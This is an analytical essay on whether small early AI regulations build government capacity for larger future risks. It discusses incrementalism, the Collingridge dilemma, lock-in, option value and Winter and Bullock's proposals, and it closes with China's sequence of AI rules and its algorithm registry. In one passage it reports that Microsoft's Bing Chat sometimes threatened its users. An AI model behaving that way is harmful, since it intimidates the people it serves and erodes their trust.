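# Incremental AI regulation as preparation for larger risks

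## What the strategy claims and the ideas it rests on

Some policymakers and scholars think governments should start regulating artificial intelligence (AI) early and on a small scale. A government would adopt a limited rule for companies that build or use AI, learn from applying it, and extend or replace it as the technology changes. Supporters accept that the first rules will deal with fairly modest harms. They worry that a larger danger may come later, and that a government with no experience of regulating AI would face it without trained staff, records of past failures or the legal power to act.

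Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe how such a danger could arise. Many products run on the same underlying model, so a minor defect in that model can spread to all of them, and the harm can reach financial markets or essential services that depend on AI. Nobody can reliably forecast the path, so they first ask for a government with the capacity and resources to act early and at scale.

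The strategy is for governments to take incremental steps now to build the regulatory capacity they will need for a later, larger risk. An incremental step here means a limited rule, institution or reporting duty that a government adopts expecting to revise or extend it. Regulatory capacity means the staff, expertise, information, legal powers and working routines that let a government make and enforce rules competently.

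That sentence contains two predictions: that administering a small rule builds capacity, and that this capacity carries over to a problem that is larger and perhaps different in kind. The second is more doubtful, because an office that has spent three years checking whether chatbots carry a label may know very little about testing how useful a model would be to an attacker.

### What a first step may leave behind

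Suppose a law requires AI developers to report serious malfunctions to a government office within a fixed number of days. The office builds skills and tools as the people it hires learn to read the reports, ask the right follow-up questions and reproduce failures on their own machines. As reports accumulate, it also gains information about what fails, how often, and under what conditions. The law provides political support and legal authority for the next step, since the office now has a legal basis, a budget and a group of legislators who know its work. A parliament that wants stronger rules can then amend a few paragraphs instead of creating a new agency.

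A government can have any one of these without the others. A voluntary testing arrangement may train excellent staff who have no power to stop anything, and a statute without funding gives power to an office that cannot use it. Some also last longer than others. Reuel and Undheim (2024) point out in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that expert knowledge of generative AI often goes out of date within months. Most of that knowledge is held by companies with interests of their own. Legal authority usually lasts longer, but how long depends largely on its form. For example, the US executive order on AI of October 2023 imposed reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

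Authority matters most when governments must act quickly. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, observes that governments facing an unexpected change often fall back on existing institutions and legal texts, because adapting those is quicker than writing new ones. The early institutions will then either "constrain" or "catalyse" whatever governments try next. Her argument explains both the strategy's appeal and its main hazard, since a badly designed institution will be just as available as a well-designed one.

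### Incrementalism

The preference for small steps is much older than AI regulation. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator who must make policy on inflation. The administrator could rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing all public controls. Or he could start with the fairly simple goal of keeping prices level, weigh it against one or two others, and ignore the rest for now. Lindblom called the first method "root" and the second "branch".

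In the branch method, officials compare only policies that differ a little from those already in force, and they return to the problem repeatedly. According to Harding University's lecture notes *Incrementalism and Implementation*, this succession of small changes is meant to avoid serious lasting mistakes. Critics complain that such officials overlook important interests. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts Lindblom's answer that every important value has a watchdog somewhere in the political system, which will protest when a policy neglects that value.

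The preparatory strategy borrows this method and adds a forecast that handling smaller problems now will prepare regulators for larger ones. Lindblom did not need that forecast. He was explaining how to decide sensibly when nobody can calculate everything, and his argument works even if the tenth step has nothing to do with the first. His method also works best when each mistake is small enough to survive and correct. There might be no second attempt with a severe AI risk, so supporters of the strategy cannot rely on muddling through once it arrives and need the learning to happen beforehand, on problems where mistakes do little damage. Relying on watchdogs is another weakness of the strategy, because people whom a future accident would harm have no particular reason to organise today.

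### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The usual argument against waiting to regulate until the danger is clear draws on the "dilemma of control" that Collingridge (1980) described in *The social control of technology*. Early in the life of a technology, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time those effects are visible, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that it is very hard to control. In his example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Once the pollution was plain, change had become slow and expensive. Part of the later difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes it to the constituencies that grow up around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

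Collingridge put little faith in better prediction, but he did not conclude that control is hopeless. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) reads him as favouring governance that adjusts to new evidence. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a study of how well countries are prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, goes further and takes the dilemma as a reason to build governance capacity before there is any proof.

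This last inference is reasonable for capacity, but it does not extend to every kind of early rule. If nobody can foresee a technology's effects, early rules will often address the wrong ones. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser give an example in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. In the first days of steam trains, authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. The dilemma does support early steps that yield information and are easy to undo.

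A related difficulty is the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), following the legal scholars Marchant and Moses, defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Reuel and Undheim use the European Union's AI Act as an example. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and legislators approved it in March 2024. Between those dates, foundation models, which are general systems that developers adapt to many uses, rose to prominence. They did not fit the draft's risk categories, so negotiators had to add provisions for them midway. Reuel and Undheim argue that the Act might have been largely ineffective against these models if they had spread after it was enacted.

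*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two call for different remedies. A parliament that could legislate overnight would escape the pacing problem and still not know what to legislate. The strategy is meant to help with both problems. Early rules bring in information, and a government that has already hired its staff, settled its procedures and passed an enabling statute has much less left to do in an emergency.

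### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when an early rule, definition or norm persists because it has become hard to change, even after people know it is poor. The standard account for politics is Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). In a process with increasing returns, each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive and makes the path harder to leave.

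Pierson illustrates the logic with an urn that contains one black ball and one red. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw raises that colour's share from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, a draw moves the share by only about 0.05 percentage points. Early draws therefore affect the final mixture most, and nobody can predict that mixture at the start. The familiar real-world example is the QWERTY keyboard, which persists because typists train on it and manufacturers build for those typists. Critics deny that QWERTY beat a better layout, and Pierson acknowledges that they contest many such examples.

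He takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, and all four could apply to a technical definition in an AI law. One example is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer has legal duties. Companies would set up compliance departments around it (set-up costs), and officials would become expert in applying it (learning effects). Other governments would copy it so that firms could follow a single standard (coordination effects), and developers would plan their next models expecting it to stay (adaptive expectations). Reuel and Undheim raise the possibility that better algorithms will later deliver the same abilities with far less computation. If that happens, all these groups will have reasons to keep a threshold that no longer picks out the right models.

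Markets correct some errors of this kind, since a rival can win customers with a better product. Pierson thinks politics corrects them poorly. Public institutions rarely face competitors, and voters have nothing like a price to help them see which policy is failing. Politicians also bear the burden of a change now, while someone else gets the benefit later. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on what he called "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The designers of a rule also often deliberately make it hard to reverse, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day.

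One exception Pierson mentions is Britain's shift to metric units. The government could make that change because the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once. By the same reasoning, a reporting form is a safer first step than a definition that companies have built whole product lines around.

Learning effects are the item on the list that poses a problem for the strategy. Supporters want officials to gain skills by operating a rule, but those skills also make the existing rule more attractive to keep. A government therefore cannot always build capacity without some lock-in.

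### Positions that resemble it

An incremental step and a weak law can look identical on paper, since both may cover only a handful of companies and impose light duties. The difference is whether, a year or two later, the government can do things it could not do before. A voluntary pledge that no office monitors leaves behind no skilled staff or records, even if its sponsors call it a first step. Advocates of immediate strict rules suspect that most small steps are like this, and the suspicion is fair wherever nobody can name the capacity a step is supposed to build.

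Waiting for evidence is a more serious alternative. Those who favour it expect to regulate better once they understand the problem, and the steam train example supports them. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, who give that example, still reject waiting. They compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up, and argue that not acting is also a decision that shapes society. Kolt and colleagues add an analogy with epidemics, in which border closures do the most good early, when information is poor, and may achieve little once everyone is well informed. The analogy supports early action only for AI harms that spread quickly and become irreversible, and it doesn't show whether a first rule would address the right problem. The argument distinctive to incremental regulation is that some of the missing evidence will never emerge by itself. Companies have little reason to publish their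 failures, so a reporting duty may be the only way to learn about them.

Others share the strategy's aim but doubt its method. They would have governments build capacity first, by hiring experts and testing models, and leave binding rules until later. The two sides disagree about whether officials can learn to regulate before any binding rules are in place.

Adaptive regulation is the idea closest to this strategy, and writers on AI often conflate the two. Reuel and Undheim took the idea from environmental management and describe it as fast, flexible, responsive and iterative. In their account, a government requires reasonable minimum standards based on what it knows now and improves them as it learns. Many existing frameworks are similarly presented as open to revision. The US standards agency NIST calls its AI Risk Management Framework a "living document", and China issued its 2023 rules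 on generative AI as "interim" measures. Kolt and colleagues note that such provisions do not specify what information should lead to a change, though they do not consider this necessarily a defect.

Preparing for larger risks takes more than a promise to revise a rule. An adaptive rule succeeds if it still fits the technology after five years, and loosening or repealing it may be a good outcome. The preparatory strategy is harder to fulfill because it succeeds only if officials can apply what they gained to a larger problem that the original rule may never have covered. Supporters may also be tempted to defend a rule that achieves nothing today by claiming it will prove useful later, which no one can refute in the meantime.

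### Four questions for every case

Because the claim is so easy to make in advance, the test has to be what happened afterwards. For each country or industry, four questions matter:

1. What capacity did the step build? A good answer names people, tests, reports or legal powers.
2. Did officials use that capacity when a larger problem came, or did they improvise something else?
3. What did small failures teach? A small failure is an incident with limited harm that reveals a weakness which could cause much greater harm. It is useful only if someone records it, works out the cause and changes a practice.
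4. What became hard to change, and did anyone try to change it after its faults were known?

A favourable answer to the first question alone proves little, since a government may build an office and then ignore it in a crisis. Even two favourable answers leave doubt, because the same government might have hired the same people without the early rule. Most AI laws are also too young to answer the second question fully. Older fields such as aviation, epidemic control and chemical regulation are useful because the larger problem has already arrived in them, and the record shows what officials had ready for it.

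## The case for small early steps, and when it fails

*Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay by Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, makes a detailed case for early preparation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and use the time to build the ability to regulate well, in case heavy regulation becomes necessary. Most of their proposals would build government capacity, but some would bind companies, for example by requiring them to report safety information to a government office. That places them between people who favour small binding rules now and people who would hire experts first and legislate later.

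Their argument has four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and dangers they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
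4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so a government cannot wait until the technology exists.

### How well the premises hold up

Winter and Bullock do not defend the premise about transformative AI, which others have debated at length. A modest chance that it is true is enough for their argument if the possible loss is large and preparation takes few resources. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) asks readers to grant only a small chance.

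They cite failed forecasts as evidence of deep uncertainty. For over a decade the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25 per cent a year. In 1992 US legislators tried to regulate home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. These failures are good reasons to avoid detailed rules for AI systems that do not exist yet, but they are also reasons to doubt anyone who claims to know which skills a future regulator will need. A secure channel for confidential company information will probably be useful whatever happens, but a set of tests for today's chatbots may not be.

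Winter and Bullock base the premise about oversight on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone thinks private individuals should be free to buy them, so even people who dislike regulation accept some rules for a sufficiently dangerous technology. The comparison does not establish whom the rules should cover. In *Shaping the AI Revolution*, a policy brief from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Mittelsteadt (2024) proposes that legislators target harmful conduct such as fraud, whatever tool the offender used, and not regulate AI models. Someone could accept that transformative AI needs oversight and still conclude that existing criminal law, with better-equipped police, provides most of it.

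The premise about lead times matters most for the strategy, because without it a government could wait. Winter and Bullock argue that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. They do not measure how long each task takes, though they describe obvious obstacles, such as private salaries that can exceed government pay by orders of magnitude. As a small piece of evidence, Mittelsteadt cites a 2020 US executive order that told federal agencies to draw up AI plans and identify which of their existing powers applied to AI. Only 12 per cent complied. He blames the order's failure to say who was responsible and a change of administration weeks after it was issued. Capacity can also fall behind after a government has built it. The US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws that engineers consult daily, developed backlogs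 as reports increased and staffing did not keep up.

If AI may advance very quickly while institutions develop slowly, preparation is urgent, but it is also more likely to come too late.

### The proposed measures and their cost

Winter and Bullock propose that companies publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information, including incident reports, to a government office. Auditors would later check whether the policies were adequate and companies followed them. The law would protect employees who warn the government about serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a rule. Agencies would test models, support outside testers, share findings with one another and with allied governments, and hire more experts than their current work requires. They would also write voluntary standards for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) from theft. Legislatures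 would let agencies update technical definitions, and the US Congress would not override state AI laws before deciding on federal ones.

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would place only a negligible burden on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. They estimate that about five companies would each have sent the bureau one email every few months. The companies suggested changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea. Producing the safety test results for such an email takes far more work than sending it, but a company that already runs those tests would have little extra to do.

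The claim is less convincing for the whole list. Winter and Bullock concede that audits cost companies more than reporting does, that badly designed reporting duties could become onerous, and that overly broad whistleblower laws might help employees leave with trade secrets. They give no measured compliance costs. "Negligible" is a fair guess for a reporting duty on a handful of very large developers, but supporting the same claim for mandatory audits would require actual figures.

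Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. The approach is "radical" because Winter and Bullock set almost no limit on the money, staff effort or political capital governments should put into being ready. They would accept a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money spent on a given measure for a five per cent chance of somewhat improving the transition to transformative AI.

### Option value

Environmental economics has a precise version of the idea that keeping choices open is worth some sacrifice. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wild land that could not be restored once developed, and whose value in its natural state would become clearer over time. They showed that a decision-maker who takes this future learning into account should place an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, on preserving the land today.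 This holds even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

A made-up example shows why waiting for information can be worthwhile. Suppose a dam would be worth 10 whether the government builds it this year or next. By next year people will know whether the untouched valley is worth 4 or 14, which are equally likely. The valley is worth 9 on average, so a planner who ignores the coming information builds the dam now. A planner who waits will build the dam and gain 10 if the valley turns out to be worth 4, but will keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 14. Waiting therefore yields 12 on average, 2 more than building at once.

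According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, delay has this value only if there is an opportunity to learn more, and a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the harm it is supposed to prevent. Both points matter for AI. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates the idea to later work by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who found a similar value in a company's freedom to postpone an irreversible investment. A parliament considering a law that would be very hard to repeal has the same reason to wait.

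Option value alone therefore favours neither regulation nor its absence. The case for some early steps on AI is stronger because some of the evidence will stay inside companies unless a government asks for it, whereas in the valley example the information arrives while everyone waits. This reasoning supports steps that obtain such information and that a later government can easily reverse. It gives much less support to adopting a licensing system or a fixed legal definition that early.

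### An illustrative calculation

A rough formula helps to show when an early step is worth taking. The numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk or policy:

Net value = (1 − a) × p × (q1 − q0) × B − c − k × K

Here p is the chance that the large risk occurs, and B is the loss that a competent government response would avert. The chance of a competent response is q1 if officials have practised on the early step and q0 if they have not. The letter a stands for the chance that the risk arrives before the new capacity is ready. The step costs c, and it has a chance k of causing lock-in, which would bring a loss of K.

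Suppose p = 0.1, q1 = 0.6, q0 = 0.2, B = 80 and c = 1, with K = 10 wherever lock-in is possible. If the capacity is certain to be ready in time and there is no lock-in, the expected benefit is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 80 = 3.2, or 2.2 after subtracting the cost of 1.

| Situation | a | k | q1 − q0 | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity is ready in time, no lock-in | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Even chance that capacity comes too late | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
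| Capacity probably comes too late | 0.69 | 0 | 0.4 | about 0 |
| Some chance of lock-in | 0 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Moderate chance of both problems | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Practice helps only a little | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

With these numbers, the step is still worth taking if the chance that it comes too late is fairly high, but not if the chance of lock-in is above about one in five. Moderate chances of both together remove nearly all its value. Even with neither problem, the step is worthwhile only if practice raises the chance of a competent response by at least 12.5 percentage points. No formula can determine whether experience with a small problem helps that much with a large one.

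The calculation also qualifies Winter and Bullock's case for almost unlimited spending. They argue that the cost c hardly matters if B is enormous. But locking in a poor early rule might leave a government handling the large risk badly, and then K grows along with B. High stakes can therefore justify a large budget for a testing office without justifying a rule that nobody can change later.

The formula leaves out any reduction in present harms, which would make the step more valuable. It also treats the size and likelihood of the danger as fixed, an assumption that supporters of strict rules reject because they want to make the danger less likely.

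### Steps that are too small and errors that are too large

Some policies achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. The political scientist Paul Schulman made this point in a 1975 article on nonincremental policymaking, using the American programme of crewed space flight as his example. Reaching the Moon takes a large commitment from the start, with many parts in place at once, so a government cannot begin by funding a small fraction of a mission. A programme below that threshold may decline instead of growing gradually.

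If controlling advanced AI is like this, governments could spend years on small rules without ever achieving control. For example, a rule that covers only some leading developers may do little if a competitor outside it can release an equally dangerous model. Supporters can reply that preparation has a much lower threshold than control. But it still has one, because a testing office with two employees and no access to the models it should test will not teach its government much. Winter and Bullock partly meet the objection by combining light duties on companies with a large public investment.

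In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error, within limits. He distinguished anticipation, which means preventing predicted dangers, from resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and learning from them. He argued that societies that try to prevent every imaginable harm spend heavily on dangers that never arrive and give up the wealth and knowledge that would help with the ones that do. But he accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well and have good reason to expect it.

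His argument gives some support to building general capacity, since skilled staff and flexible budgets help with many kinds of surprise, but it counts against rules written for one predicted catastrophe. Like Lindblom's branch method, it assumes that a society can survive its errors, which is why supporters of early steps want officials to practise on lesser problems.

But small failures may not resemble a serious one, and a good record can also mislead officials. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

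Companies also adapt to whatever officials measure. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that they learn to design products around regulatory categories, so compliance can rise while the harm moves elsewhere. His working paper has no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible and would give regulators false confidence.

The best answer to these doubts is that some working routines will probably carry over from small failures to large ones, even though knowledge of what went wrong may not. Officials who have handled minor incidents know whom to call at each company, how to protect trade secrets and which questions produce evasive answers. That could be worth 12.5 percentage points. This benefit is narrower than supporters sometimes suggest, and officials gain it only if the early step includes real incidents.

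### Whether a weak first law helps a stronger one

Early regulation can also change the politics of later regulation. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that AI safety advocates used their political influence too soon. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they pushed for binding rules against dangers that had mostly not yet appeared. Companies and the public saw the drawbacks of such rules immediately, while the benefits lay in the future. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, got to know each other and practiced their arguments while fighting it. Some advocates had also relied on the threat of AI-designed pathogens, and they lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited.

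Leicht thinks governments should have concentrated on public AI safety institutes, which could build expertise and a reputation without attracting the same resistance. He cautions that his advice assumes danger will grow fairly smoothly and produce warnings along the way, and that waiting for a better political moment could be disastrous if it jumps suddenly instead.

Drawing on Germany and California, Michael Pahle and colleagues suggested in a 2018 study in *Nature Climate Change* that early climate measures can remove obstacles to stricter ones. Subsidies for renewable energy, for instance, lowered its cost and created companies and workers who gained from further climate policy. Governments could then adopt demanding measures that would have failed at the start. The study illustrates a mechanism with favourable cases, so it does not show that weak laws usually lead to strong ones.

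The two accounts differ mainly in who benefits from the first step. A solar subsidy gives money to people who will lobby for more. Most voters would notice no benefit from an AI reporting duty, and the companies subject to it have an obvious reason to resist the next one. The duty may create a few supporters, such as auditing firms and the officials who use the reports, but they are unlikely to match the solar industry soon. The climate evidence is therefore a reason for AI regulators to look for early steps with visible beneficiaries, but it offers little assurance that just any small law will gather support by itself.

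Leicht's account also has a weakness, because nobody knows how later bills would have fared without the early campaigns. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York have since passed transparency laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Opposition to SB 1047 evidently did not prevent these narrower laws, though it may have kept them narrow.

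In the formula, an early law raises q1 if it makes later action politically easier. If the law instead convinces legislators that they have already dealt with AI, q1 could fall below q0, and the law would then do harm even if it cost nothing.

### Strict rules now

Some people want governments to go much further immediately. Winter and Bullock describe proposals to prohibit some AI research, or to require a licence that a developer could get only by proving its system safe, much as a drug company must prove a medicine safe before selling it.

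The case for adopting strict rules from the start is strong if the danger is close and a government will get only one chance to act. A reporting office may then see the danger coming but have no power to stop it. Licensing could directly lower the chance of a disaster, while reporting can only inform later decisions. Supporters of strict rules can also cite long lead times, since a licensing authority takes years to build too, and each year of delay gives AI companies more customers, money and political influence with which to resist it. Leicht grants that if 2022 to 2024 was the only opportunity, safety advocates should have asked for more.

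Winter and Bullock object that authoritarian governments would continue the research, so restrictions in democracies might not reduce the overall risk. They add that advanced AI might itself prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that the most sweeping proposals have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The last point is useful to a lobbyist this year, but it is not an argument against the rules themselves. The objection about foreign research is stronger, but it depends on how quickly other countries could catch up and whether they would agree to similar limits. Winter and Bullock assert answers to these questions without examining them.

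Strict rules are compatible with building government capacity, because a licensing authority would need the same testers and incident reports that Winter and Bullock recommend. The disagreement is over whether companies may continue as before while the government builds that capacity.

### Permissionless innovation

Writers such as Adam Thierer instead favour what they call permissionless innovation. According to Winter and Bullock, these writers want governments to enforce existing laws, help industry set voluntary standards, and otherwise let people build and sell new AI systems without prior approval. Nuclear power is the usual example of the harm that overregulation can do. Winter and Bullock do not share the overall position, but they concede that excessive regulation arguably deprived the world of cheap, clean energy, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early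 from air pollution that more nuclear plants could have prevented. People harmed because a technology never spread are hard to count, so regulators seldom hear from them.

Mittelsteadt also argues that nobody can find all of a technology's dangers in a laboratory, so society discovers many of them only through widespread use. A rule requiring developers to certify a model as free of risk would demand something impossible and prevent the experience that might make AI safer. This is a serious objection to licensing, but it has less force against incident reporting, which records what widespread use reveals. Despite his strong preference for free markets, Mittelsteadt himself wants more money and staff for federal agencies, surveys of AI adoption and government studies of particular threats.

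Some opponents go further and fear that giving officials the power and staff to intervene may lead them to see problems everywhere. Winter and Bullock take this concern seriously and answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies closely. They add that evaluating models or protecting whistleblowers gives officials few opportunities for abuse. They leave wider emergency powers out of their programme, partly because of a dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic. In their view, department officials appear to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for its position in a contract negotiation.

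Supervision by politicians protects against overzealous agencies, but not against the politicians themselves. One reader responding to Bullock pointed to a US Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 on the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency. By the reader's account, the president can now remove its members at will, which makes it hard to keep an expert staff and an open exchange of ideas. If so, the capacity that one administration builds could disappear under the next or be used for very different purposes.

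### How much evidence to require first

Many opponents of a particular AI rule do not object to regulation in principle but want better evidence before a government commits itself. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this kind of reason for vetoing SB 1047, and several members of Congress had complained that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado asked governments to first establish the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. This is a reasonable test for any expensive restriction. Without it, legislators could easily burden AI developers over a danger that people with search engines already pose.

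Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Nobody came to harm, and other developers could have learned from the episode, but Microsoft never published a report on what had caused it. Companies also have reasons to avoid creating evidence. Lawyers commonly advise them against writing down dangers in their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

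Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of them and partly met five, while Britain had met only one, by creating a government AI institute.

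They also compare current demands for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for decades. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show that today's sceptics are wrong about AI, and some of them have no stake in the industry.

Some of the 15 goals would also do more than collect information. One would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could expose the company to large damages. Another would require an outside assessment of each advanced system, and a slow assessor could delay a release if the law required the assessment before sale. Casper and colleagues respond to the general worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones by saying that legislators would still have to be persuaded by what the rules revealed. That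 is a fair answer when new duties need new legislation, but it is weaker for liability, which a court can impose without another vote.

The two sides disagree less about simple reporting duties than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues direct their closest criticism at a call for evidence-based policy by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. But Bommasani and colleagues wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", and they also favoured incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain that they did not say what regulators should do to bring these about.

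Agreeing on what to do once the reports come in is harder. Winter and Bullock would have governments act when it becomes clear that regulation is necessary, but people who disagree about AI now will probably disagree about when that point has come. Another of Bullock's readers also thought that deciding when to use the option was the harder problem. As a partial solution, Winter and Bullock suggest that legislators write a conditional rule in advance, to take effect only after a specified event. A law might require outside approval for new models once government testers find that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. Sceptics could accept such a law because it would impose no burden if the danger never appeared. However, both sides would have to agree on a test beforehand, and the government would already need people competent to run it.

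## China's sequence of AI rules since 2021

Since 2021 China has regulated AI one application at a time, starting with the algorithms that choose what people see online and most recently reaching companion chatbots. The European Union instead chose a single comprehensive law. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, argued in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that China's approach was steadily giving officials know-how and tools they could reuse. His claim applies the first prediction of the preparatory strategy to a real government.

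Sheehan ranks control of information first among Chinese leaders' goals, followed by addressing the social harms of AI and leading the world in the technology. Because the leaders were not trying to prepare for a catastrophe, China is a test of whether small rules build regulatory capacity as a by-product.

### Five rules in five years

The first rule began with a dispute over a news app, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024). Toutiao, made by the company that later created TikTok, used an algorithm to pick each reader's stories. In December 2016 its founder told a business magazine that the app didn't need an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but now software was making that choice. Party newspapers attacked the app, and in April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC),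 the internet regulator, ordered app stores to block its download for three weeks.

The rule on recommendation algorithms followed in December 2021. Platforms had to promote approved content and let staff adjust lists of popular topics by hand. Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations, and companies could no longer use algorithms for "unreasonable" price discrimination. Another provision protected delivery riders. It was a response to a September 2020 magazine article that described how delivery apps' time limits drove riders to run red lights. An engineering manager at one delivery company told Sheehan that changing the algorithm became a top priority, but riders' conditions seem to have stayed harsh.

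Face-swapping prompted the second rule. In February 2019 an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a television drama, and the video spread widely. That August a face-swapping app became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The CAC quickly issued a vague rule on online video in November and replaced it three years later with a fuller one on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound or video that AI generates or alters. The new rule required providers to check users' real names, prevent fake news and label content that might mislead people. The technology company Tencent had promoted the term "deep synthesis" because it sounded less sinister than "deepfakes", but this may have backfired, since the broader term also covered harmless products.

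The CAC completed that rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On paper it applied to chatbots, but officials soon decided it was inadequate. Labels help with fake videos but do much less about what a chatbot writes, and the rule did not cover offline AI services. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required providers to ensure that training data and output were both "true and accurate", which no developer of language models knew how to do. Companies and scholars objected, and officials were increasingly worried about holding back the industry. Sheehan calls the final version of July 2023 "significantly less restrictive". Zhang adds in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that the final version focuses on services offered to users and leaves developers room to improve the underlying models.

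In March 2025 the CAC issued further rules on labelling AI-generated content. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of that year's developments, explains that providers must now mark such content with both a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file's metadata. The rules aim to make the content easier to trace and harder to misuse.

The newest rule covers AI services that imitate human companionship. Asia Times describes teenagers who harmed themselves after suggestive conversations with chatbots, and a 75-year-old man who asked his wife for a divorce because he had become attached to an AI avatar. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025, and Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) dates the final text to 10 April 2026. Providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine and give extra protection to children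 and the elderly. The law firm Latham & Watkins adds that they must assess safety before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

| Subject | Final text | In force | What it reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | March 2022 | Content categories from a 2019 rule; the government's habit of keeping registers |
| Deep synthesis | November 2022 | January 2023 | The algorithm registry; labels from the 2019 video rule |
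| Generative AI | July 2023 | August 2023 | The registry, security assessments and content rules |
| Labelling | March 2025 | September 2025 | The labelling duty of 2022 and a technical guide of 2023 |
| Human-like interaction | April 2026 | July 2026 | Algorithm filing and security assessments |

### How the algorithm registry works

The registry is the part of the sequence that officials have reused most. The Chinese government has long kept registers of things such as construction projects, books and websites, and in 2019 the CAC started one for blockchains. The 2021 rule added one for algorithms. Sheehan worked out the procedure from the rule and from a user manual on the registry's website:

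1. A company checks whether its algorithm can influence public opinion or "have social mobilization capabilities". If so, it must file within ten working days of starting the service.
2. It enters the algorithm's name, type and use. It also lists the datasets it used for training and states whether the input includes biometric or identity information.
3. It uploads an "algorithm security self-assessment report", in which it judges its own risks. The Chinese word for "security" can also mean "safety". The manual does not specify the report's contents, but Sheehan thinks companies follow a CAC document of 2018 on internet services.
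4. The CAC publishes a short, non-technical summary and keeps the rest confidential to protect trade secrets.

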